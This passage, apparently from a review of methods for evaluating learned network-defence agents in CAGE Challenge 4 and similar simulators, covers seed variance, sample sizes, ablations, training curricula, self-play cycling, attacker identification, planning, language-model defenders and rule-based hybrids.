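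Pairing should help less in CAGE Challenge 4, where the choice of network explains little of KEEP's variation. Rice and colleagues found that it narrows their intervals only modestly. But pairing requires nothing extra, and it lets anyone check a published result seed by seed.

### Three layers of randomness in KEEP's results

A learned defender's score depends on the environment seed, the policy seed and the training seed. Rice and colleagues separated the effects of the first two by running the released KEEP on the same 100 environment seeds with several policy seeds.

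| | Stock attacker | Wrecker |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between scenarios | 21.0 | 41.1 |
| Standard deviation within a scenario, from KEEP's own sampling | 59.4 | 321.0 |
| Share of variance from KEEP's own sampling | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| Standard error of a 100-episode average | 6.3 | 32.4 |

KEEP draws each action at random from the probabilities its network produces. A different draw early in an episode can change what the attacker and the simulated users do later, and the 88.9% includes all of these effects. Its 95% interval runs from 71.6% to 99.8%, and the estimate falls to 72.0% without the five most variable scenarios.

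The official evaluation script fixes the environment seed but not the policy seed, so each published average comes from one random run that nobody can reproduce exactly. The top two entries in Challenge 4 finished 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, 100 episodes are too few to establish which is better. In one pair of runs of the unchanged KEEP, one run beat the other in 66 of 100 episodes, a difference that would be significant under a simple test. Running the same policy twice before comparing it with anything else shows roughly how large these chance differences are.

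A deterministic playbook makes no random choices, so it produces the same result whenever the environment seed is the same. The noise in its score comes entirely from the tester's choice of seeds, and only new seeds add information. With 12 parallel workers, KEEP's version of the evaluation script builds only 12 scenarios and replays them to fill 100 episodes. For a deterministic playbook, those 100 episodes would contain only 12 distinct results, each repeated eight or nine times.

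### How many episodes to run

For a 95% interval that extends h points either side of the estimate, the number of seeds is

n = (1.96 × s / h)²

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. Suppose two defenders face the same attacker and each has KEEP's within-scenario standard deviation of 59.4. Then s is √2 × 59.4, or about 84, and an interval of plus or minus 10 points needs about 271 episodes for each defender. Pairs of identical KEEP runs had standard deviations from 62.1 to 101.1, which would put the requirement anywhere from about 150 to 390.

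Even with an interval that narrow, the chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points is only about 50%. Raising it to 80% requires about 553 episodes.

D combines four noisy scores instead of two. If all four vary as much as KEEP does against the stock attacker, the requirement doubles to about 542 seeds. A more damaging attacker raises it much further. KEEP's scores against the stock attacker and Wrecker would require about 4,100 seeds for plus or minus 10 points, even if the playbook added no noise. That precision is unnecessary when the losses run to a thousand points, and an interval of plus or minus 50 would need about 164 seeds.

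Some differences are too large for noise to explain. When Wrecker replaced the stock attacker, KEEP lost 928 more points and H-MARL Expert lost 706 more, so D for this pair is −222. Treating the four averages as independent gives a 95% interval from about −305 to −139. This interval excludes zero, so the new attacker clearly hurt the released KEEP more, in points, than the released H-MARL Expert.

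A tester who compares several defenders, attackers and measures should name one main comparison in advance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is 64%.

### Why more episodes can't replace more training runs

The result for KEEP and H-MARL Expert applies to two particular sets of trained parameters, which is enough for an organisation that plans to deploy exactly those policies. Claiming that a training method produces robust defenders also requires accounting for the third layer of randomness.

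Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from scratch with three training seeds, after fixing faults in how its trainer used random numbers. Against the stock attacker, the final versions averaged −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, a spread of 126.7 points. One matched the released policy's average of −191.34, and the other two fell short. Two of the three were still improving when training stopped, so part of the spread may come from differences in learning speed.

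The standard error of an average over k training runs, each tested for m episodes, is

standard error = √(training variance / k + episode variance / (k × m))

Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. The three retrained versions have a standard deviation of about 66 points. This estimate is very rough because it comes from only three runs, but combining it with KEEP's episode-to-episode variation shows the problem.

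| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 66.8 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 66.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 21.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 21.1 |

Running one policy for 100 times as many episodes barely reduces the error. Spreading the original 100 episodes over ten policies cuts it by two thirds but requires nine more training runs.

Treating every episode as an independent test of the training method is a mistake that Makin and Orban de Xivry call inflating the units of analysis. *Analyzing nested experimental designs* describes the same error in biology, when researchers count several images of one sample as separate samples.

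The error can make an uncertain result look conclusive. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP on four seeds with and without the check that makes it wait for a busy agent. After 400 updates, the version with the check led on all four seeds, by 82 to 460 points, and every interval calculated over episodes excluded zero. But the interval for the average lead across the four seeds ran from −0.4 to 500 points. The check probably helps, but its average benefit is very uncertain with only four training seeds.

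Even the direction of an effect can depend on the training seed. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training three times against a milder version of Wrecker, then tested each result with three policy seeds. One continuation gained about 70 points on average, while the other two lost 52 and 124. Each continuation's score moved in the same direction in all three tests, so someone who repeatedly tested only one could have drawn a confident conclusion about further training that the other runs might contradict.

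A hierarchical bootstrap accounts for variation between training runs and between episodes within a run. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes the method for repeated diagnostic tests on the same animals. For learned defenders, the tester draws training runs with replacement in each round, then draws episodes within each chosen run. If all the runs used the same environment seeds, the tester should draw one set of seeds per round and use it for every chosen run and for the playbook. If several people wrote playbooks, the tester can draw authors in the same way as training runs.

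The bootstrap still needs enough runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow, while those from about ten worked well when the results covered several tasks. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap by default and Student's t intervals when the data meet their stricter assumptions. Three or four runs are too few to check those assumptions, so the tester should report every run's result.

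### What a single score leaves out

A precise score can still be hard to interpret. Against the stock attacker in Challenge 4, KEEP orders 77.5 Restores per episode, and the one-point charges for them make up 41.4% of its total loss. H-MARL Expert orders 37.2, and the charges make up 27.3% of its loss. Restore charges account for 40.3 points of the 50.9-point gap between the two defenders, but a reader who saw only the scores might assume that H-MARL Expert was much better at protecting users.

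Against Wrecker, Restore charges are only 6.6% of KEEP's loss and 4.9% of H-MARL Expert's, whereas they make up a large part of the loss against the other attacker. A tester can calculate D with and without the charges to see how much of the difference comes from them.

The way a policy chooses actions matters even more. The same KEEP checkpoint averaged −187 when it sampled its actions and −552 when it always took the most likely one. An organisation might prefer the most likely action because the responses are more predictable, but it could learn little about how that mode performs from a score published for sampling. The tester should choose the mode using the training attackers, then keep it for every test.

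Several measures beside the score make these differences visible.

| Measure | What to report | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker success | How often the attacker reaches its goal, per step and per episode | Some attacks fail by chance, whatever the defender does |
| Time to containment | Steps from a machine's compromise until it is clean | Leaving out machines that were never cleaned makes a poor defender look fast |
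| Needless disruption | Restores and isolations of clean machines per episode | A percentage hides how many there were |
| Worst episodes | Average result in the worst 5% of episodes | With 100 episodes, it depends on only five of them |

*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) treats how often the attacker achieves its final objective as the main security outcome. It gives less weight to the share of attacker actions that fail, because some would have failed even with no defender present. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* adds the share of machines free of the attacker and the mean time to recover, the average number of consecutive steps a machine stays compromised.

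Even a count of compromised machines depends on when the simulator takes it. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that an attacker can take over a machine and the defender can clean it within the same step. A count at the end of the step misses the intrusion, so they record the highest number of compromised machines at any point in the step.

Their results also show why the worst episodes should be reported separately. On MiniCAGE, they trained 25 defenders with the standard Challenge 2 reward and 25 with a simpler reward for keeping the network clean, then tested each for 1,000 episodes. The simpler reward gave a better average, with 1.29 compromised machines per step against 1.41. But it did worse in the worst 5% of episodes, with 3.11 against 2.02. An organisation that could survive frequent small intrusions but not a single severe one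 might reasonably choose the defenders trained with the standard reward, despite their worse average.

### How common weak evaluation is

McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security and checked each for 11 pitfalls. Every paper had at least two, and the average was 5.8.

| Pitfall | Clearly present | Partly present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
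| No evidence that training had settled on a stable policy | 28 | 19 | 47 |
| Missing training settings | 21 | 24 | 45 |
| No analysis of variation between training runs | 38 | 6 | 44 |
| Hidden information treated as visible | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Incomplete description of the task | 4 | 35 | 39 |
| Changes in attackers or systems not handled | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| Gains not traced to the learned policy | 15 | 18 | 33 |
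| No good case for using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 | 29 |
| Oversimplified test environment | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Task modelled incorrectly | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Assumptions that would fail in deployment | 10 | 9 | 19 |

Two thirds of the papers did too little to examine variation between training runs, and more than half did too little to address changing conditions. Of these conditions, papers most often failed to handle changes in the behaviour of others in the environment. A network defence paper, for example, might assume that the attacker never changes. A paper with both faults can't support a general claim that its training method produces defenders that withstand new attackers.

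These rates may not hold for network defence. Only seven of the 66 papers concern autonomous cyber defence, and the review leaves out systems with several cooperating agents, such as the defenders in Challenge 4. Two reviewers judged every paper and initially agreed on 81.5% of their ratings. They settled unclear cases in each paper's favour, so the counts are, if anything, too low.

For Challenge 4, Rice and colleagues examined five published sets of results and found that none gave all the information needed to compare its scores with another's. The plus-or-minus sign also means different things in different papers. Masukawa and colleagues use it for the spread between the averages of three 500-episode runs, which is 1.42 points for the retrained KEEP. Other papers use it for the spread between single episodes, which is about 61 points for the released KEEP.

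### A reporting checklist

Rice and colleagues propose five disclosures for any Challenge 4 score, covering the trained policy, the sampling, the scoring rule, the attacker and how actions were counted. Extended to a comparison with a playbook under a changed attacker, they become the following list:

- the exact checkpoint and code version of the learned defender, and whether it is a released policy or a retrained one
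- the exact version of the playbook and its detection rules, who wrote it, and how much practice it had against the training attackers
- the number of training runs, every run's result, and how the tester chose any run singled out for the comparison
- whether the policy samples its actions or takes the most likely one, with the environment and policy seeds
- the number of episodes, and whether each reported spread is between episodes, policy seeds or training runs
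- the network, the scoring rule and any charges for defensive actions
- every attacker, with its code if possible, and which ones played no part in building either defender
- the number of defensive actions ordered and the number carried out, with Restores listed separately
- all four average scores, D with its interval, and the scale chosen before the test
- attacker success, time to containment, needless disruption and the worst 5% of episodes for each defender against each attacker
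- the score of every episode, so that others can recalculate D on a different scale

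## Training and design choices that affect robustness

Average scores can establish that a new attacker hurt a learned defender more than a playbook, but they don't reveal why. The defender may have trained on too few attackers, guessed wrongly who was attacking, or followed a rule that blocked the response it needed. An ablation can separate these causes. The tester rebuilds the defender without one design choice, keeps everything else the same, including the amount of training, and runs both versions against an attacker that neither has met:

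effect of the choice = J(defender with it, held-out attacker) − J(defender without it, held-out attacker)

Both scores should be averages over several training runs. The tester should also calculate the difference for the training attackers, because a choice that raises scores equally against training and changed attackers has improved the defender in general rather than its robustness specifically. Much of the published evidence covers only the training attackers.

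### Training on a mixture of attackers

A policy trained on one attacker can exploit that attacker's habits. Training on a mixture maximises the weighted average Σ wᵢ × J(d, aᵢ), so a trick that beats one attacker raises the average only if it doesn't lower the scores against the others too much. Responses that work against the whole mixture may also work against an attacker outside it, but training doesn't guarantee this, because a large neural network can learn a separate response to each attacker in the mixture.

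*Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2025) tested mixed training in Yawning Titan, which simulates a network as a graph of connected machines. Each machine's vulnerability is the probability that a basic attack on it succeeds. The attacker can also move between machines, use a zero-day exploit that works even on a machine with zero vulnerability, or end the game and collect its reward. The defender can harden, scan, restore, isolate or reconnect machines. Its sensors detect 60% of attacker activity and wrongly flag 10% of harmless activity.

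The two attackers can take the same actions but have different goals. The ransomware attacker earns its reward by controlling at least 80% of the network, and the espionage attacker by reaching the data on one high-value machine. Both learned by playing against the defender as it trained.

The researchers trained four defenders for 3,500 games each. Two were specialists, one trained only against ransomware and the other only against espionage. The "alternating" defender was a single policy that faced one of the two attackers at random in each game. The "hierarchical" defender faced the same kind of mixture but had two subpolicies and a manager that chose between them at fixed intervals. The alternating and hierarchical defenders therefore had about half as much practice against each attacker as the specialist did.

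On a network of 50 machines, the alternating defender won 31% of its games against ransomware, the highest win rate of any pairing and higher than the ransomware specialist's. No defender won more than 4.6% of its games against the espionage attacker. Averaged over both attackers, the hierarchical defender won 17.6% and the alternating defender 17.25%, more than either specialist. The hierarchical and alternating defenders trained on almost the same mixture, so their similar results suggest that the separate subpolicies contributed very little.

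The scores are harder to interpret because the ranking of the defenders depends on which average is used. A defender receives 5,000 points for a win and nothing for a loss, and loses points for its actions either way. The espionage specialist had the best mean score against the espionage attacker, and the hierarchical defender had the best overall mean, 383.28. But the alternating defender had the best interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the results, with −326.01 to the hierarchical defender's −369.52.

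Against the espionage attacker, the defenders won less than 5% of games, so the interquartile mean leaves out every win. It measures only the penalties for the defenders' actions in games they lost. If waiting carries no penalty, a defender that never acted would score zero, which is higher than any of them scored.

Only the specialists faced a type of attacker absent from their training. Galinkin and colleagues conclude that the specialists' skills transferred, though imperfectly, and point to the espionage specialist's results against ransomware. But they also call that specialist's interquartile mean against ransomware truly poor, so the evidence for transfer depends on the measure. The mixed defenders never met a third type of attacker, so their results show that one policy can cover two known goals better than a specialist can, but not that it is robust to an unknown attacker. The study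 also doesn't compare the defenders with a playbook or report variation between training runs.

A third attacker would be easy to create because the existing two differ only in what they are rewarded for. The new one could, for example, be rewarded for controlling the five best-connected machines. The tester would train some defenders against one existing attacker and others against both, with the same total number of games, then run them all against the new attacker. As a further control, the tester would train defenders against several independently trained ransomware attackers, to check whether any gain from training against both attackers comes from their different goals or just from more varied opponents.

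Wolk and colleagues' RandomMeander experiment offers slight support for training on varied attackers. Of the defenders that got worse, the one trained on randomly varied attackers declined least.

### Curricula of harder attackers

A policy that begins training against a strong attacker on a large network may lose whatever it tries, which gives the training algorithm little to learn from. A curriculum starts with easier tasks and makes them harder as the policy improves. Any resulting robustness could come from the variety of tasks, from their order, or from the policy learning more in the time available.

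In *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025) built a curriculum on FARLAND, a training environment from the research organisation MITRE and the US National Security Agency. The curriculum varied the size of the network, the number of machines already compromised, the attacker's goal, and how much ordinary-looking activity the attacker used as cover. It became harder when the policy's average score passed a set level and easier when the score dropped.

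The researchers' main test included an attacker that flooded a service from a single machine to make it unavailable. One policy had trained only against this attack, and the other had trained on a curriculum that included data theft and ransomware but not this attack. After five million training steps, the researchers ran both policies for 100 episodes on a network of 200 machines. The curriculum policy was better at stopping the attack, while the policy trained only against it kept services running better when nobody was attacking.

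This is some of the most direct evidence that training choices can help against a held-out attacker, but the specialist's defeat is suspicious. It implies negative regret, since the defender trained on the new attacker was worse at stopping it than the defender trained on the curriculum. The specialist probably trained badly because it faced a hard task from the start. If so, the curriculum's advantage may come from easier learning rather than better generalisation.

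The held-out attack may also have closely resembled one used in training. The researchers used several attack types, including flooding from multiple machines at once, and the one they left out of training was flooding from a single machine. Leaving out every form of flooding would make a clearer test.

Molina-Markham and colleagues also compared ways of ordering the tasks, but judged them only by progress during training. Raising the difficulty step by step led to mastery of harder tasks than choosing tasks at random. Making small changes to the tasks in no particular direction produced a higher average reward, but on easier tasks. Starting with an unusual attacker, such as one that does nothing, could make training fail completely. Including such attackers throughout training raised the average reward by 10–15%.

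The missing ablation would train four defenders for the same number of steps, against either one attacker type or several, with the same tasks either in order of rising difficulty or shuffled. All four would then face the same held-out attacker. If the defender trained against several attacker types on shuffled tasks does as well as the one trained on the full curriculum, variety caused the gain and the order didn't matter.

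### Self-play and why it can cycle

In self-play, the attacker and defender learn by playing against each other. A defender that relies on one attacker's habits soon faces an attacker that has dropped them, so self-play could in principle supply the variety that fixed scripts lack. Hicks and colleagues accept fixed attackers for debugging but warn that training on them alone is likely to produce policies that fail elsewhere, so they recommend letting attackers and defenders evolve together where feasible. This is expert advice rather than an experimental result.

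Self-play can also go in circles. Suppose an attacker chooses one of two servers to attack and the defender chooses one to guard. The defender wins if they choose the same server. Let the attacker choose server A with probability ½ + x and the defender guard it with probability ½ + y. The defender then wins with probability

½ + 2xy

If the attacker favours A, the defender gains by guarding A more often. Once the defender favours A, the attacker gains by moving to B, and the defender then follows. If both adjust at the same time by a small step size η, the updates are

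new x = x − 2ηy and new y = y + 2ηx

so that

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + 4η²) × (x² + y²)

The two policies circle the balanced point, where both choose at random, and drift slightly further from it with each update. Each side keeps beating the opponent's latest policy without becoming harder to beat in general.

In *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, Hammar and Stadler (2020) saw similar behaviour in a small intrusion game. The attacker tries to reach a data server through intermediate machines, while the defender strengthens machines or improves their monitoring. The game ends when the attacker takes the server or the defender detects the attack. The researchers trained both sides for 10,000 iterations of 2,000 game rounds, with five training seeds, in three versions of the network.

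The researchers tried to prevent cycling with an opponent pool, which keeps earlier policies so that training can bring them back as opponents. A defender that has switched to guarding B still faces attackers that tend to target A. With the pool, the policies settled after about 1,000 iterations in the two networks with strong initial defences. In the network with weak defences, they oscillated more and more widely.

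Training against a fixed opponent produced mostly deterministic defenders, which learned where that opponent would strike next and defended there. The policies that converged in self-play chose at random between several actions, since an adaptive attacker can learn to get around a predictable defence. A playbook could do the same by placing its decoys at random.

Hammar and Stadler measured how often the attacker won against the defender training alongside it, so their results don't show how well the defender handles held-out attackers. A low attacker win rate could also mean that the attacker had learned badly. A tester can check for cycling by saving both policies at intervals and running the final defender against all the earlier attackers. If it loses to an attacker that an earlier defender could beat, it has forgotten how to counter that attacker.

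To isolate the benefit of self-play, the tester can train three defenders for the same number of games: one against fixed scripts, one in self-play without a pool, and one in self-play with a pool. All three should then face scripts that another author wrote. Potteiger and colleagues retrained KEEP against a learned attacker, but this resembles only one round of self-play.

### Identifying the attacker and switching policy

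A defender can also keep a specialist for each known attacker and choose between them as evidence arrives. Foley and colleagues won the first CAGE Challenge by training a controller to choose at every step between specialists for the BLine and Meander attackers. They also tested a selector that always knew the attacker's identity and another that chose at random.

| Who chooses the specialist | Against BLine | Against Meander |
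|---|---|---|
| Trained controller | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Selector that knows the attacker | −10.70 | −6.12 |
| Random choice at every step | −41.68 | −33.52 |
| Always the wrong specialist | −38.52 | −61.05 |

The controller did about as well as it would have with perfect knowledge of the attacker. Choosing specialists at random did far worse, so much of the gain clearly came from selecting the right one. Against BLine, random switching lost slightly more points than always using the wrong specialist, so a selector that switches back and forth between two policies can do as badly as one that consistently picks the wrong policy.

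Foley and colleagues tested only the two active attackers that the controller had trained on. An unlisted attacker creates a problem that more practice with the listed ones can't solve. A selector that estimates probabilities would calculate

P(type | alerts) = P(type) × P(alerts | type) / Σ P(listed type) × P(alerts | listed type)

The probabilities of the listed types always add up to one. Suppose a new attacker produces a set of alerts that BLine would produce with a probability of one in a million, and Meander with a probability of one in 100 million. If the selector starts with equal probabilities for the two, it will then assign BLine a probability of 99%, although the alerts fit neither. Selectors that don't calculate probabilities have the same weakness if they must choose from a closed list. FOE-Dreamer's opponent model, which was trained on only two attackers, could make a similar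 mistake.

Potteiger and colleagues trained an attacker to beat Cardiff University's entry in CAGE Challenge 2, which used a hand-written selector. The entry failed badly against this attacker, but the experiment didn't test whether the selector caused the failure.

A tester could find out whether the specialists or the rule for choosing between them was the problem by rerunning the learned attacker against each Cardiff specialist alone and against a version that chooses at random. If one specialist alone holds the attacker off, the rule was the problem. If both fail, a better way of choosing wouldn't have helped. The tester should also train a new attacker against each version, because the existing one learned to beat the specialists and the rule in combination.

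Behaviour trees organise the switching more flexibly. A behaviour tree is a hierarchy of conditions and actions, each of which returns a status of running, success or failure. A "fallback" node tries its branches in order until one succeeds. A tree could run the BLine specialist while the alerts match BLine, try the Meander specialist if they stop matching, and turn to a cautious general policy if neither fits. Potteiger and colleagues describe two earlier projects, their own from 2024 and one led by Samaddar from 2025, that used such trees in Challenge 2 to change policy when the attacker's behaviour changed. By their account, the attacker's behaviour changed only from one fixed attacker to another, so these projects aren't evidence about unlisted attackers.

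A tree could be more robust than a plain selector because of its general branch. A tester can measure the branch's value by running the tree with and without it against a held-out attacker. The branch's trigger needs tuning on the training attackers alone. For example, the branch could activate when the alerts are less likely than those in 99% of training episodes. A playbook could serve as the general policy.

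### Planning during the episode

A defender that plans during the episode needs less advance training against particular attackers, but its choices depend on its model of how the attacker behaves.

*Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) builds a causal model of Challenge 2 from its source code. At each step, the planner samples possible states of the network and searches a tree of future actions and observations. A causal graph of which variables affect which others lets it skip combinations of actions that cannot improve the result. With less than 15 seconds of search, the planner matched or beat defenders that had trained for hours. It also did significantly better than the same kind of search without the causal graph, which is evidence that the graph contributed to the gain.

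The researchers prove that the planner approaches the best possible strategy as search time grows. The proof applies to the modelled game, which includes a function that generates the attacker's actions, so it does not cover an attacker that behaves differently.

*Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*, the later work by Hammar and colleagues, reduces the amount of search needed. It first calculates a rough base policy by grouping similar states and beliefs. During the episode, it improves on that policy by looking a few steps ahead. With a one-step lookahead, the rule in simplified notation is

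response = the u that minimises cost(b, u) + α × E[later cost under the base policy]

where b is the current belief and α, a number below 1, gives less weight to later costs. The average E is over what the model predicts will happen after response u. Hammar and colleagues prove that looking ℓ steps ahead limits the shortfall from the best policy to at most 2αˡ/(1 − α) times the error in the estimated later costs, where the exponent l stands for ℓ. A longer lookahead tightens the limit, but "best" again means best in the model.

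Their running example shows how a new attacker can mislead a planner. For one server, the penalty is 2 for failing to recover it when it is compromised and 1 for recovering it needlessly. In the model, a safe server has a 20% chance of being compromised at each step. If quiet readings are a third as likely on a compromised server as on a safe one, a single quiet reading lowers the planner's estimated probability of compromise to about 8%. The expected immediate penalty is then 0.15 for waiting and 0.92 for recovery, so a planner that counts only the immediate penalty waits.

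Suppose a new attacker succeeds half the time and causes no extra alerts. The true probability of compromise is 50%, so the average loss is 1 from waiting and 0.5 from recovery. The planner still waits, and simulating more futures with the old attacker wouldn't fix the error.

Hammar and colleagues assume a fixed attacker strategy. If the strategy changes, someone has to update the model, and the planner can then adapt within seconds. Hammar's thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), calls the assumption of a perfect model unrealistic because defenders are often wrong about their opponents. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes a system that infers the attack sequence during the incident and plans the recovery around it. This system doesn't need to assume a fixed attacker strategy, but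 it would still plan for the wrong attack if its inference were wrong.

Three runs against the same held-out attacker would separate the effect of planning from the effect of knowing the new attacker. The base policy runs first without planning, then with planning and the old attacker model, and finally with planning and an accurate model of the new attacker. The gain from the first run to the second measures how much planning helps when the attacker model is wrong. The gain from the second to the third measures the value of knowing the new attacker. If a playbook could call the same simulator, it should get the same three runs.

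### Language-model defenders

A general language model is trained on large amounts of text, not on thousands of episodes against BLine or FiniteStateRedAgent, so it has less opportunity to learn patterns specific to those scripted attackers. It may also recognise attack techniques that the simulator never included, but its general knowledge can lead to poor decisions when the simulator's rules differ from those of a real network.

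In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) connected language models to Challenge 4 and designed a way for them to communicate with defenders trained by reinforcement learning. They describe this as the first study of language models in a setting with several cooperating defenders, and report strengths and weaknesses in both kinds of defender. They aimed to compare the two kinds and see how they work together, not to measure how either copes when the attacker changes.

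Even if a model was never trained against the simulator's attackers, its training data may include the public code for the CAGE Challenges and the many public papers describing the attackers' scripts. Testers should therefore use an attacker created after the model's training data ends. They can also replace telling names, such as "operational server", with neutral codes. If the score then collapses, the model was relying on the names rather than on evidence from the network.

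Prompts can also leak information to the model, for example by stating that the attacker wants to disrupt the operational server. The tester should run the model with and without that statement, and give the playbook's author the same description of the attacker.

Some systems combine a language model with other components that may account for their performance. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* uses a fine-tuned model to propose responses and selects the one that should lead to the fastest recovery. It tracks progress through yes-or-no stages, such as whether someone has preserved forensic evidence. Comparing the full system with one that takes the model's first suggestion would measure the effect of selection. Testing the fine-tuned and original models on an incident type absent from the fine-tuning data would show whether fine-tuning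 helped or narrowed the model's responses.

In a mixed team, the tester can replace the language model with a trained policy, then with a simple rule, while leaving the other defenders unchanged. If the team does as well against the held-out attacker with the rule, its robustness didn't depend on the language model.

An episode of Challenge 4 has 500 steps and five defenders, so a team of language models could make up to 2,500 decisions. Running 100 episodes against an old attacker and 100 against a new one could take half a million model calls, which can be expensive. A tester who can't afford that many can run fewer episodes, but should report the wider interval that results.

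### Hybrids of rules and learning

Rules can limit what a learned policy may do, set the target of its actions, or take over when it seems to be failing. Some defenders that the published comparisons count as learned used such rules.

Action masking removes actions that are impossible in the current situation, such as reconnecting a machine that is already connected. Hicks and colleagues recommend it because it saves training time. Molina-Markham and colleagues generate their masks from a formal description of when each action applies. Masking shouldn't reduce robustness if it removes only impossible actions, but it might if it also removes actions that seem unhelpful. Orson Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues (2025), in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, note that the winner of Challenge 2 used expert heuristics to simplify its choice of actions. If such a simplification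 removes a response needed only against a new attacker, the policy can't choose that response, however well it has trained.

A tester can check whether restricting a defender's actions affects its robustness by retraining it with the full set of actions for the same number of steps, then running both versions against the held-out attacker. If the unrestricted version is also worse against the training attackers, it may just need more training with the larger set.

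Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, split each decision between a learned policy and a fixed rule. For Challenge 4, their defender, TERLA, learns to choose among five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host". The rule then picks the machine. It ranks machines with alerts for both a malicious process and a malicious connection first, then those with only a process alert, then those with only a connection alert. TERLA defended about as well as an ordinary PPO policy and used its actions more efficiently.

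Dudman and Bull designed TERLA to handle different networks, and they didn't vary the attacker in their tests. The targeting rule could help against a new attacker because it works the same way whoever causes the alerts. But an attacker could divert the rule, like a simple playbook, with false alerts on an unimportant machine.

Testing four versions of the defender, which combine a learned or hand-written choice of action with learned or hand-written targeting, would show which part matters. The version with two hand-written parts is a playbook, so the experiment would also compare learning with rules. All four versions should handle busy agents the same way. TERLA receives no new observations until its current action finishes, so it cannot send orders that the simulator would drop.

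Rice and colleagues report the clearest result for a hybrid defender facing an attacker absent from training. Their supervisor helped KEEP far more against Wrecker, the unseen attacker, than against the stock attacker. A backup rule can therefore help a great deal against an unfamiliar attacker even when it makes little difference against a familiar one.

A more realistic test would use a supervisor that reads only alerts, not the true state of the network. It would run the supervisor with KEEP, on its own, and with a policy that acts only on the supervisor's orders. It would also run KEEP with as many extra Restores as the supervisor orders, but at random times, to check whether the supervisor's timing matters or KEEP simply restores too few machines. If the supervisor does as well without KEEP as with it, the robustness comes from the supervisor's rule.
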